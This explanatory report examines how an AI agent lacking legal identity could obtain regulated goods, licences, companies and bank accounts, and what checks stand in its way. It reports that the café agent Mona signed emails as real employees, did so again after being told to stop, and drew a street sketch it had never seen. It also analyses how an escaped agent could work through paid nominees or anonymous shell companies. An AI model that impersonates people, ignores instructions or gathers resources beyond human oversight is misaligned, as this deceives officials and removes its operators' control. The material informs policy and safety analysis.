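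It is still unsettled who is legally responsible when an agent hires a person for a task. In *AI is hiring*, Mixon (2026), the managing attorney of a California appeals court, imagines a gig worker who breaks an ankle while photographing warehouse equipment for an AI agent, and asks who counts as the employer. Mixon also asks who authorised the entry when an agent sends a stranger into an occupied apartment. If the agent has a principal, the injured worker can at least start with a claim against the principal. Otherwise the obvious targets are the warehouse's owner and the platform, which both have assets and an address. A platform that expected to pay for such injuries would have good reason to identify its customers or refuse dangerous tasks.

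A staffing agency is a better workaround than many contractors. The agency employs the worker, checks the documents, withholds the tax, buys the insurance and sends its client a single bill. An agent that found such an agency would not have to be an employer, and could pay in advance to remove the risk of default. But the agency would be placing its employee in a workplace that somebody else controls, so it would normally want a client that can sign its terms, take responsibility for safety on the site and share the cost of a lawsuit. Paying more in advance would cover only the client's share of the lawsuit.

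## Regulated materials, permits and licensed services

The law forbids a company that sells radioactive material or morphine from supplying a customer who lacks the right permission. By contrast, a staffing agency that turns away an unidentified client is making a business decision, which a higher fee might change.

### How a licence differs from a price

Regulated goods can require a licence as well as payment. An authority issues the licence, which usually states who may have the goods, where they may keep them and what they may do with them. The holder normally cannot sell or lend it. If a pharmacy in Denver closes, for example, the business that buys its shelves and stock needs its own registration before it can take over the morphine.

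Some licences have a market price. New York taxi medallions sold for more than $1 million each around 2014, and a bar owner in California can sell a liquor licence. But California investigates the buyer before it approves the transfer, so the buyer needs to be someone the state will accept as well as someone who can pay.

Licensing also puts the seller at risk. Suppose a distributor's business is worth $15 million and would be worth almost nothing without its licence. If one illegal sale carries a 10% chance of losing that licence, the sale has an expected cost of about $1.5 million before any fine, even if the goods cost $5,000. A rich agent could offer $2 million, but such an offer would make the distributor suspicious, and a manager who fears prison may refuse any sum.

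A buyer without a licence can still get some regulated goods from illegal sellers, who have no licence to lose. People have bought drugs with cryptocurrency on hidden websites for more than a decade. However, these sellers may cheat the buyer, and somebody still has to collect the parcel.

### Buying a radioactive source

Companies that inspect pipelines use a radioactive metal, iridium-192, to photograph the inside of welds. The metal comes in a sealed source, a small capsule that keeps it from spreading. Regulators sort radioactive material into five categories by danger, and a typical source for this work is in category 2. According to World Nuclear News' *US investigation highlights risks from licence fraud*, quantities in categories 4 and 5 are unlikely to cause permanent injury.

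In the United States, anyone who wants to buy a sealed source needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from an "agreement state", according to GAO's *Nuclear Security*. An agreement state is one to which the NRC has handed over part of its authority. For a pipeline inspection company, the purchase goes roughly like this:

1. Application. The company gives its name, the address where it will keep the source, the type and maximum amount of material, and the purpose. It names a radiation safety officer and supplies evidence of that person's training. A manager signs.
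2. Review. The regulator examines whether the applicant is a real business with a real need, and usually visits an unfamiliar applicant before issuing a licence.
3. Security. The company investigates the background of every employee who will have unescorted access to the source, and takes their fingerprints. It also installs alarms and makes arrangements with the local police.
4. Order. The seller confirms with the regulator, or through an official database, that the company's licence covers this type and quantity of material.
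5. Delivery. The seller and the company agree when the shipment should arrive. An employee receives it, and both companies report the transfer to a national tracking system.
6. Use. Trained radiographers take the source to the pipeline and keep watch over it. Iridium-192 loses half its radioactivity every 74 days, so the company has to order replacements several times a year, and the seller checks the licence each time.

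The security requirements in step 3 come from the NRC's *Physical Protection of Byproduct Material* (2013), which followed years of concern about radioactive sources after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Many of these duties last as long as the company has the source. PolicyRisk's *NRC Clarifies What Counts as a Radioactive Materials Security Slipup* lists possible violations, including not testing the alarms, not securing the vehicle that carries the source, and not contacting the local police every year.

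Software could draft the application, plan the deliveries and keep the records, but it could not hold the licence, because the NRC's rules, like those for bank accounts, require a legal "person". An agent also has no fingerprints, and no premises to inspect unless a legal person provides them. It could not take over an existing licence either, since a transfer needs the NRC's written consent.

An agent that only wants radiographs of welds does not need its own radioactive source or a licence to hold one. It could pay a licensed inspection company to make them, if the company accepted it as a client. Licensing restricts who may have the source more than who may buy the results.

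### Undercover purchases

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested the controls on radioactive material three times. Its investigators set up companies with no real business and tried to obtain the material.

In the 2007 test, GAO investigators got a licence from the NRC. According to GAO's later summary, they also got agreements to buy devices that together contained a dangerous quantity of radioactive material. They did not take delivery, partly because they had nowhere to store the material safely. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the NRC suspended its licensing programme until it could improve its screening. It also stopped presuming that applicants were truthful and meant no harm.

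The GAO tried again with three licence applications and succeeded once. According to White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, its orders with two sellers could then have brought it twice the quantity that the licence allowed, which would have required additional security.

The most recent test began in 2020 with five shell companies in four agreement states. According to the NRC, it was meant to check whether the regulators had fixed the earlier weaknesses, and it also covered customs checks on imports. The GAO reported in July 2022 that two sellers had accepted its orders for category 3 material and shipped it. The investigators refused the packages on arrival, and the material went back.

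Sellers of category 1 and 2 radioactive material must independently verify a buyer's licence. The NRC's proposed rule, *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability*, would extend that duty to category 3 and require regulators to check more carefully that licence applicants are genuine.

Three tests in fifteen years are a small sample, and the GAO designed them to find weaknesses. They still show that the licence requirement has failed to stop determined people, in one case after regulators had reformed it twice. They are weaker evidence about an agent acting alone, because the GAO's testers were people backed by a government agency. The most recent purchases also did not include the more dangerous categories, where the checks on buyers are stricter.

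The NRC is meanwhile relaxing some of its rules as part of a general revision that President Trump ordered in 2025. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), proposed in April, would change the security rules for the most dangerous radioactive sources. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Beefs Up Rules to Shield Radioactive Materials Better*, companies would no longer have to check every week that their category 2 material is still there or reinvestigate staff every ten years, and they would hold security refresher training every three years instead of every year. A September timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gives March 31, 2027 as the date of the final rule.

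In May the NRC (2026) also proposed a new class of general licence for some radioactive material. A general licence covers everyone who meets its conditions, often without an individual application. The change would remove one official check on the buyer, but the holder would still have to be a legal person.

### Drugs, chemicals, synthetic DNA and chips

Other dangerous or strategic goods leave more of the checking to the seller. The table shows who needs permission and who examines the buyer.

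| Goods | Does the buyer need permission in advance? | Who checks the buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| Category 2 radioactive source, US | Yes, a licence | The regulator, then the seller |
| Controlled drugs, US | Yes, a registration, or a prescription for a patient | The authorities, then the distributor or pharmacy |
| Ingredients for explosives, EU | Members of the public do, and some countries allow them none | The seller |
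| Synthetic DNA | Usually not | The seller, in most cases voluntarily |
| Advanced AI chips, US | Not for ordinary use inside the country | The exporter, and the Commerce Department if the sale needs a licence |

The American system for controlled drugs resembles the one for radioactive sources. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and doctors, and a business needs a separate registration for each main site. Distributors must identify and report orders that are unusually large or frequent, or that depart from a customer's normal pattern. A patient needs only a prescription, but a doctor may write one only for a legitimate medical purpose, so an agent, which has no body to treat, does not qualify.

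In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the DEA's database of suspicious orders contained reports from only 8 of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. Three large distributors agreed in 2022 to pay up to $21 billion to settle claims over their part in the opioid epidemic. Most of the pills had gone to pharmacies with valid registrations. The controls therefore did badly at limiting how much registered buyers could get, which is a different failure from supplying unregistered buyers.

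Chemicals with many ordinary uses are harder to license, because farms, schools and cleaning companies buy them every day. Since 2021, an EU regulation has barred members of the public from buying certain ingredients for explosives above set concentrations, unless their country has a licensing system and grants them a licence. A business can buy them without a licence, but the seller must ask for proof of identity, the company's trade and the intended use, and must report a suspicious order within 24 hours. In July 2023, the US Congress let a programme that set security standards for sites with dangerous chemicals lapse.

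Synthetic DNA has the weakest legal controls of these goods. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies, which can screen both the sequence and the customer. To screen a customer, a company checks who is ordering, whether they work for a genuine institution and whether they have a plausible use for the material. Laws on dangerous pathogens and on exports bind buyers and sellers of certain sequences, but at the start of 2026 no general law in the United States, the EU or the UK required companies to screen every customer.

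The American framework of 2024 requires scientists with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, so it puts no duty on a company that sells to private customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Senators introduced a bill in early 2026 that would make screening a legal duty. The European Commission also proposed a legal duty to screen in its Biotech Act of December 2025. Under the UK's voluntary guidance of October 2024, companies should screen and customers should choose companies that do.

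Many large DNA companies have voluntarily screened customers since 2009 through an industry consortium, but this screening appears unreliable. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 companies with the FBI's knowledge, and 36 shipped orders that should have prompted further questions. An unidentified buyer may therefore meet less resistance from a DNA company than from a bank, although it would still need a laboratory and people to use the DNA.

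Export controls on AI chips depend on where the chips are going. An American company that buys advanced chips for its own data centre in Texas needs no export licence, but a seller that ships them abroad may need one that names the recipient and the final user. The terms change often. In January 2026, for example, the Commerce Department began to review licence applications for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

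Export rules also depend on where the buyer and its parent company have their headquarters. An agent with no principal has no headquarters or parent company, so an exporter could not tell which rules applied. Official guidance lists a customer's reluctance to explain how a product will be used as a warning sign. An exporter that deliberately ignores such signs can be liable for the consequences, so a careful one would probably refuse the sale.

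Some exporters are careless, and smugglers often evade the controls on AI chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during the previous year. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, in which a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. The buyers in that case, however, were people and companies with legal identities. An agent can also avoid exporting a chip by renting time on one in another country, if the company that runs it accepts the agent as a customer.

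### Professionals and their clients

A capable agent can write a contract or analyse accounts itself, so it would hire a lawyer, notary or auditor mainly for the legal effect of a licensed person's work. The professional cannot provide that effect without knowing who the client is.

A lawyer must check for conflicts of interest before accepting a case. If an agent wants to sue a computer dealer, the lawyer must check that the firm does not already represent the dealer and is not acting against the agent's principal in another dispute. In the UK, lawyers who handle property sales or set up companies must also verify the client's identity and find the beneficial owner. American lawyers have no equally broad duty. In 2023 the American Bar Association changed its model rules to require lawyers to assess the facts of each case before taking it on, but each state decides whether to adopt the change.

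Global Witness, a group that campaigns against corruption, secretly filmed meetings at 13 law firms in New York and published the results in 2016. Its investigator asked how to bring suspicious money into the United States, and lawyers at 12 of the firms offered suggestions. The meetings were preliminary, and none of the firms took the investigator on as a client. An agent might therefore get advice before anyone asks for its identity, but it needs advice less than any other part of a lawyer's work.

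A notary certifies who signed a document. In the United States, the signer appears before the notary, in some states by video, and proves their identity. A German notary must also consider whether the parties have the legal capacity to make the deal. If a notary certified a software agent's signature as a person's, the certificate would be false.

Doctors can sometimes treat a patient without establishing the patient's legal identity. For example, a hospital treats an unconscious accident victim before it knows their name. But there has to be a patient whom the doctor can examine and who, if conscious, can consent. A hospital might well let an agent pay for somebody else's operation, but paying would not give the agent the right to choose the treatment or see the medical records.

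Auditors need people who accept responsibility for the accounts. Before taking on a company, an auditor considers the integrity of its owners and managers and checks that the audit firm is independent of them. The managers must acknowledge that they are responsible for the accounts and, at the end of the audit, confirm in writing that they have given the auditor all the relevant information. If they refuse, the auditor cannot give the usual favourable opinion. An agent could not give that confirmation, even if it kept the business's books perfectly.

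### Andon Café and BankID

The startup Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026. Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini model, managed it with a budget of about $21,000. Andon Labs signed the lease and formally employed the staff, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which summarises the company's account of May 4. Mona read the lease and listed tasks that included registering the food business, getting the landlord's approvals and paying a $13,000 deposit on time.

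Many Swedish public services require an e-ID, an electronic identity document. *When you receive your personal identity number*, Informationsverige's official guide for newcomers, lists three kinds. The best known is BankID, which a group of banks developed and people order from their own bank. Monperrus, a critic of the system, calls it almost a monopoly. Users confirm each login or signature with a personal code or a fingerprint, usually on a phone. New users need a Swedish identity number and an account with a participating bank, so BankID relies on the identity check the bank has already done.

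Mona could not get its own BankID, regardless of its budget. Norway has a separate system with the same name, which causes similar trouble for agents that shop for a known user. In *Ukens notater #91* (Staugaard, 2026), a Norwegian blogger recounts that BankID stopped his shopping agent on its first purchase. He thought it obvious that he should not give the agent access to his BankID. The agent now prepares each order, and he approves the payment on his phone.

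Mona obtained a permit for outdoor seating from the Swedish police. Andon Labs explains that Mona applied through a police website that "didn't require BankID" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The application included a sketch of the street, which Mona had drawn without having seen it. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona's later attempt succeeded.

It is less clear how much of the food registration Mona handled. Euronews (2026), citing Andon Labs, credits the agent with securing permits in general, and Business Today's *Meet Mona, the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that it applied for food permits. If a website required BankID, an Andon Labs employee must have logged in, even if Mona prepared every answer.

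| Requirement | What Mona did | What a person or company provided |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | Read it and planned the work | Andon Labs signed it |
| Employment | Chose the staff | Andon Labs was the employer |
| Food registration | Put it on the task list and reportedly applied | A legally responsible business and, for any BankID login, a human |
| Outdoor seating | Applied online and revised the application | A business with a street address |
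| Alcohol permit | Wrote to the licensing officials | Employees' names, which Mona used without permission |

Mona's most serious misconduct was in its emails about the alcohol permit. PYMNTS reports that Mona signed as an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. The company told it to stop, but it then signed as another employee. Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe* also reports both incidents. Mona could use employees' names because an email does not prove who wrote it. A BankID login would have prevented this.

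Before granting an alcohol permit in Sweden, the local authority examines the finances and conduct of the people behind the business, who normally also have to pass a test on alcohol law. An agent could probably answer every question correctly, but the authority needs to know that the responsible people can. Until June 1, 2026, a bar or restaurant also needed its own kitchen to get a permanent permit to serve the public, according to Verksamt's *Food service requirement abolished*. Andon Café had no stove, which might have been a problem in April but would not be now.

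Willison objects that Mona wasted the time of police officers and suppliers who had never agreed to take part in an experiment. He wants human operators to review any action by such an agent that affects outsiders. Such a review would probably have caught the imaginary street sketch and the borrowed names, but it would have reduced the independence that Andon Labs wanted to test.

Despite its permits, the café has not been a success. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days and that running Mona often cost at least as much as the café took in.

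Emrah Karakaya, a professor at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology quoted by Fresh Cup, asks who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. EU food law places the main responsibility on the "food business operator", which must be a natural or legal person. The café's website names a company, Vectorview AB, as its operator, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*. An inspector who found spoiled food there would know which company to order to fix the problem, no matter how many of the decisions Mona had made.

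## Acting through human nominees and companies

Mona could run a café in Stockholm because a company signed the lease, employed the staff and answered to the food inspectors. An agent with money but no such company could try to pay for one, or pay a person to sign in its place. This is the best reply to the limits described so far, because if the agent can hire one of the billions of people who have a legal identity, it does not need its own.

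### What a nominee supplies

Suppose an agent wants to keep its own servers in a small rented warehouse. It finds a retired electrician who will act as its nominee for $2,000 a month. The table shows what he adds and what he could do with it.

| The nominee supplies | The agent can then | The nominee can also |
|---|---|---|
| A signature | Rent the warehouse and order electricity | End the lease |
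| Title | Have servers that a landlord or thief may not lawfully take | Sell the servers and keep the money |
| A bank account | Pay suppliers by transfer and receive income | Withdraw the balance |
| A licence | Use regulated goods or services | Stop cooperating, or lose the licence by lending it |

Nominees are often legal. An investor who wants privacy can have her lawyer hold shares for her, and she can sue if he sells them and keeps the proceeds. The agent cannot sue the electrician, who legally owns the servers. It can also lose them even if he is honest. If he dies, they go to his heirs, and if he goes bankrupt, his creditors can take them. A foundation like Truth Terminal's removes some of these risks, but the people who run it then have the same power over the assets as the electrician.

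Criminals also use nominees they cannot take to court, relying instead on family ties, loyalty or the threat of violence. An agent could threaten to expose a nominee who cheats, but it would probably lose its property in the process.

The nominee risks prosecution as well. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers pose as Americans. The scheme had brought in more than $17 million from jobs at over 300 US companies. Working through someone with an American identity let the workers earn money from companies that would not knowingly have hired them, but the scheme ended and she went to prison.

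A nominee who tells the bank that he is the real owner of a business run by an agent might be telling the truth, whereas a money launderer's nominee would be lying, because the agent cannot own anything and no other human is secretly the owner. The agent's nominee is more likely to get into trouble when the bank asks who controls the business or where the money came from. If the agent uses the account for fraud, the nominee may be the only person the police can charge.

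### What $100,000 buys

Suppose the agent gives a nominee $100,000 to buy equipment. He charges 40% more than the ordinary price, and there is a 20% chance that the agent loses everything because he disappears, the police arrest him or someone freezes the money. If nothing goes wrong, the agent gets equipment with an ordinary price of about $71,400. Allowing for the risk, it gets about $57,000 worth on average:

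$100,000 × (1 − 0.20) / (1 + 0.40) ≈ $57,000

Paying in ten instalments of $10,000 helps if the risk comes from dishonest nominees who steal the first payment they receive. The agent loses one instalment to each dishonest nominee and then tries someone else. If one nominee in five is dishonest, the agent loses $2,500 on average before it finds an honest one, and the remaining $97,500 buys equipment worth about $69,600.

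Instalments do not raise the average value the agent receives if each one carries its own 20% risk, for example because customs officers might seize any shipment. The average stays at about $57,000, but the agent is much less likely to lose everything at once.

The prospect of future orders can also keep a nominee honest. If equipment is his only cost, he spends $7,140 of each $10,000 order and keeps about $2,860. Stealing the payment would gain him the extra $7,140 but lose him his earnings on later orders, so he would be worse off stealing if he expects at least three more. If he knows that an order is the last, he would gain by stealing the payment. A rich agent with long-term plans can keep promising more business, which gives it an advantage over a one-time customer.

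This works best for goods that leave the nominee's hands. If the servers stay in his name, each delivery increases what he could take. After ten honest orders he would own $71,400 of equipment, as much as he would earn from 25 more orders. Nominees are therefore better for buying things an agent will use up than for holding its wealth.

### What Russia pays for restricted goods

Nobody has measured what nominees charge software agents. The 40% markup comes from Russian companies, which also depend on intermediaries. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western countries banned many exports to Russia, and its companies turned to suppliers and traders elsewhere.

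*From Sanctions to Price Surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) compared the prices of sanctioned and non-sanctioned goods sold to Russia before and after the invasion. For China and Turkey, it also compared exports to Russia with exports to other destinations. *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (Ma, 2025) reports that sanctioned products cost 40% more than non-sanctioned ones overall. Turkish exporters' prices for sanctioned goods rose by 25% to 55% compared with other exports.

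The median price of sanctioned Chinese goods sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024. Ma contrasts this with a 9% rise for goods from other countries. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) instead gives 9% as the rise for similar Chinese goods sent to other countries, which fits the researchers' description of their method better. For example, Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13% fewer, so the average price doubled.

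Other estimates range widely. *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) found that companies supplying Russia had raised their prices by 9% on average, excluding freight. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that in 2025 Russia paid China about four times as much as China's other customers did for 50 types of goods that matter most to Russia's war effort. But Russia already paid China a premium before the war, and its premium across all suppliers was below 50% for most of the war. The results also depend heavily on how the researchers handle outliers and combine different products.

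With the same 20% risk of total loss, the agent would end up with about $73,000 worth of equipment on average at a 9% markup, but only $20,000 worth at a 300% markup. A rich agent could still buy something it badly needed, even at the higher markup.

But Russia could not get everything it wanted by paying higher prices. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues' *Trade sanctions* (2025) reports that Russia's purchases from the sanctioning countries fell by 55%. Russia replaced part of that supply through other countries, but its total imports of sanctioned products still fell by 27% through 2023. Russian firms that had relied on these imports cut their output by 14%.

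The comparison with Russian importers could mislead in either direction. A nominee who buys ordinary computers for an agent breaks no export ban, so he might charge far less than Russia's suppliers. But an agent would probably lose more of its orders than Russian importers do, because they are legal persons with staff who can inspect a shipment and lawyers who can pursue a local trader.

### Companies without human members

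An agent would be safer if it could use a person's legal identity once and then do without the person. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that this might already be possible in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015). His argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules themselves. It has three steps:

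1. A human forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. The company's operating agreement commits it to do whatever a piece of software decides.
3. The human leaves, and the company continues without any members.

The software would still not be a legal person, but the company would be. The company could own the servers and sue a supplier, and no nominee would hold title to anything.

Lynn LoPucki, then at UCLA, extended the argument in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He argued that software could control most types of company in most countries, and that governments often could not tell who controlled the companies they registered. A company could also move to another jurisdiction if its own tightened the rules. LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime, where having no human to punish is an advantage.

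In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), the lawyer Matthew Scherer rejected Bayern's argument, arguing that it relies on isolated provisions and ignores the purpose of the statutes, which assume that a company has members. The model law on LLCs that many states follow dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern treats this as a default that the operating agreement can override. In Scherer's view, legislatures that gave business owners flexibility did not mean to allow companies without owners.

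Scherer's reading seems more likely to persuade a judge, who would have to decide whether the legislature had accidentally given software most of the powers of a person. But the company could operate for years before anyone brought the question to court. The legal uncertainty has also lasted. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) mentions a 2023 essay, co-written by Nay, which said that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge.

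Even if Bayern is right, the company would need a tax number and a bank account, and it would have to name a human to get either.

### Manfred's company

On May 1, 2026, ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company. According to JBizNews, ClawBank pointed to the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio and said Manfred had acted without direct instruction. Manfred also obtained a federal tax number, an insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and was preparing to trade cryptocurrency, according to TodayOnChain's *AI agent forms its own company, gets ready to trade crypto*. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes a post in Manfred's name that read "I do not need permission to exist."

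These reports rely on ClawBank's account. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) repeats the claim that no human signed the founding documents, but explains why that claim is hard to reconcile with the tax rules. An application for a tax number must name an individual as the responsible party, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) defines as someone who actually controls the company and its money. The IRS does not accept nominees, and the company must report a change of responsible party within 60 days.

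ClawBank has not said whom the application named. Its developer, Justice Conder, is an obvious possibility, but the published accounts do not confirm this. If the application correctly named him or another human, that person controlled the company, and Manfred was doing their paperwork. If Manfred controlled the company, any human named on the form was a nominee, and the application was inaccurate. An IRS website may issue a number in either case, so the number does not prove that the answers were true.

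The bank account raises the same problem. BlockEden.xyz points out that any identity document the bank accepted must have belonged to a human, unless the bank made an unexplained exception. ClawBank said only that the company operates within existing US rules, including those on ownership and tax.

A similar case with a known owner shows how much an agent can do. In Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude*, a company founder describes how Claude registered a Delaware LLC, applied for its tax number and prepared its bank account application. The founder had already passed Meow's usual identity check, and Meow's partner bank reviewed the application before opening the account. Manfred may have done as much, but ClawBank's announcement is weak evidence that a company can exist without a human behind it, because it does not identify the company's owner.

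### Experiments with anonymous companies

An agent might also try to buy a company without giving anyone's real name. A shell company, which has no real business, costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. Corporate service providers set up these companies and sometimes supply nominee directors and shareholders. International standards require that each company be traceable to its beneficial owner, which in practice depends on the provider checking the customer's identity.

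In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether providers do so. In 2010 and 2011 they posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 email enquiries to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. They randomly assigned different versions of the email. Some appeared to come from harmless customers, while others suggested corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the rules, or offered extra money for confidentiality. The researchers recorded which documents each provider asked for but did not buy the companies.

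Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none at all. Many providers never replied. If silence is counted as a refusal, about one in 12 enquiries in the international sample and one in 11 in the American sample led to an offer of an anonymous company. Providers in tax havens were unexpectedly strict, making such an offer in response to one in 25 enquiries, compared with one in eight in developed countries.

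Among providers in the international sample, extra money reduced demands for certified identity documents from 18.9% of enquiries to 14.2%. Offers that required no documents also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, though this difference could be due to chance. A customer who wanted complete anonymity did better by asking more providers than by offering more money.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared these results with a second round in 2020 and 2021, by which time many countries had tightened their rules. Yet offers of anonymous companies rose slightly, from about one in 11 enquiries to one in 10. The increase may mean little, because the researchers approached a different mix of providers, but there was no sign of improvement.

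This is better evidence about software agents than most studies of human customers, because everything took place by email and the consultants did not exist. A capable agent could write the same messages. However, these were offers rather than completed purchases, and a provider might ask for documents later. The agent could also lose a company held in an invented name. If ownership were disputed, it could not produce the owner named in the company's papers, and a real person might persuade a court that the company was theirs.

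The company would also need a bank account for many purchases. In a later experiment, the researchers set up 12 real shell companies and tried to open accounts for them. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) explains that the researchers chose some countries for their reputation as tax havens and others for their high risk of corruption. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, reported that banks distinguished little, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. The amount of money on offer made no difference.

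The researchers suggest that banks follow fixed routines instead of weighing each customer's risks and rewards. The experiment suggests that a rich agent cannot expect better treatment for being rich, and that an ordinary-looking nominee with a valid passport may face only routine questions. It does not show that banks will open an account for anyone.

### Who has to report a company's owners

The United States tried to close the gap with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. The law required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury, under a test similar to the one banks use. Reporting began in 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States and American owners of foreign companies. Only certain foreign companies that register to do business in the country must still report.

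Arbel, Goldstein and Salib noted in *How to Count AIs* (January 2026) that these exemptions still applied. BlockEden.xyz lists the act as an obstacle for Manfred, but the exemption covers an Ohio company. Many states also do not ask who owns an LLC. Delaware's form requires only the company's name, its registered office and an agent who can receive legal papers. For an American company, the IRS and the bank are therefore more likely than any ownership register to demand a human name.

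A register is also unreliable if nobody checks its entries. The UK created a public register of beneficial owners but for years accepted their details without proof. Findley and Gullo's team found an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". In November 2025, the UK began to require directors and owners to verify their identities. This should remove invented people, but a real nominee can still appear on the register.

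### Registered companies for agents

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that AI agents could run openly. They call it an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Like other companies, it would be a legal person. It would work like this:

1. A human registers the company and discloses who owns it. Any later change of ownership takes effect only once the register records it.
2. The owner gives an AI manager a secret key. Whatever the manager signs with the key binds the company.
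3. The manager can give other agents limited permissions, for example to make purchases of up to $100.
4. A seller checks the agent's signature and permissions against a public register, which takes a fraction of a second.
5. If something goes wrong, the victim can sue the company, and investigators can trace it to its human owner.

Arbel and colleagues also want the law to avoid having to decide whether seventeen copies of a model working together are one agent or seventeen, which is often unclear. Their proposal would treat everything done with a company's key as the company's act. The agents that run the company would need its money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have a reason to share the key only with agents whose goals matched theirs, and to avoid lawsuits that could cost the company its assets.

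The scheme would burden everyone involved. The human owner would have to invest money and give up anonymity. The company could not disown an order on the grounds that the wrong agent had used its key. Sellers would have to install the checks and might lose customers who refused to register. Injured people might recover too little, because the owner would usually lose no more than the amount invested. Courts could make the owner pay more in some cases, for instance if the owner had invested too little or used the company for fraud.

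Some critics would object that the scheme gives dangerous agents a lawful way to grow rich. Arbel and colleagues reply that such agents would look for resources anyway, and that a court can take money from a registered company more easily than from a hidden one. If these companies came to control much of the economy, governments could tax them and redistribute the proceeds. That reply assumes that governments would still be able and willing to act against companies the economy depended on.

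Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary registration to be enough. They want the law eventually to require registration for agents that take significant actions, and to make businesses check for it. Some sellers would prefer not to know who is buying, so the proposed penalties include making a seller that skips the check share liability for harm.

An agent with no principal would probably be worse off under this system. A company that rents out computing power could sue a registered customer but might face penalties for serving an unregistered one. Arbel and colleagues describe an escaped agent in this position as "effectively unbanked". It would have to find a human willing to register as its owner, and that person could close the company after paying out all its money as dividends. The agent would still depend on a nominee, who would now have to accept public responsibility and would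 probably want a higher fee.

Delaware proposed a more cautious version in July 2026. Nay, who presents the plan with Delaware's Secretary of State, Patibanda-Sanchez, is chief executive of Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state. An AI agent would manage the daily affairs of an "artificial intelligence company". One person or organisation would be the company's only member and would have to keep it adequately funded. The member would be liable for the company's debts only after failing to fund it or using it for fraud or a deliberate violation of the law.

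These companies could operate only in a supervised trial. A committee would decide which ones to admit, and each would have to log its activities and tell its business partners that it was part of a test. Officials could suspend a company or ask a court to dissolve it. The programme would exclude banking and end after 30 months. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that without a lawful option in the United States, such businesses will move abroad or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. A company with a willing member could lawfully let its agent own property and sue. An abandoned agent could not apply until it found someone to be its member.

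## Large purchases: official scrutiny and limited supply

An agent can buy under the name of a human signatory or a registered company. But the more it spends, the more likely it is to attract official scrutiny or to find that sellers do not have enough of what it wants. Both obstacles also hinder buyers whose legal papers are in order.

### Who reports what in the United States

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires American banks to send reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Other laws require buyers to report certain purchases themselves. The table shows the main reporting duties in 2026.

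| Event | Who reports it | To whom | Can the purchase go ahead at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $10,000 in cash in one day | The customer's bank | FinCEN | Yes |
| A suspicious transaction, usually of $5,000 or more | The bank | FinCEN | Yes, unless the bank refuses it |
| More than 5% of a listed company's voting shares | The buyer | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes the report | Yes |
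| A merger or acquisition above $133.9 million, with exceptions | The buyer and the target | The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department | No, the parties usually wait 30 days |
| Foreign investment in certain sensitive businesses | The parties | The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States | In some cases only after 30 days |
| A home bought through a company without a mortgage | Nobody, since a court struck down the rule | None | Yes |

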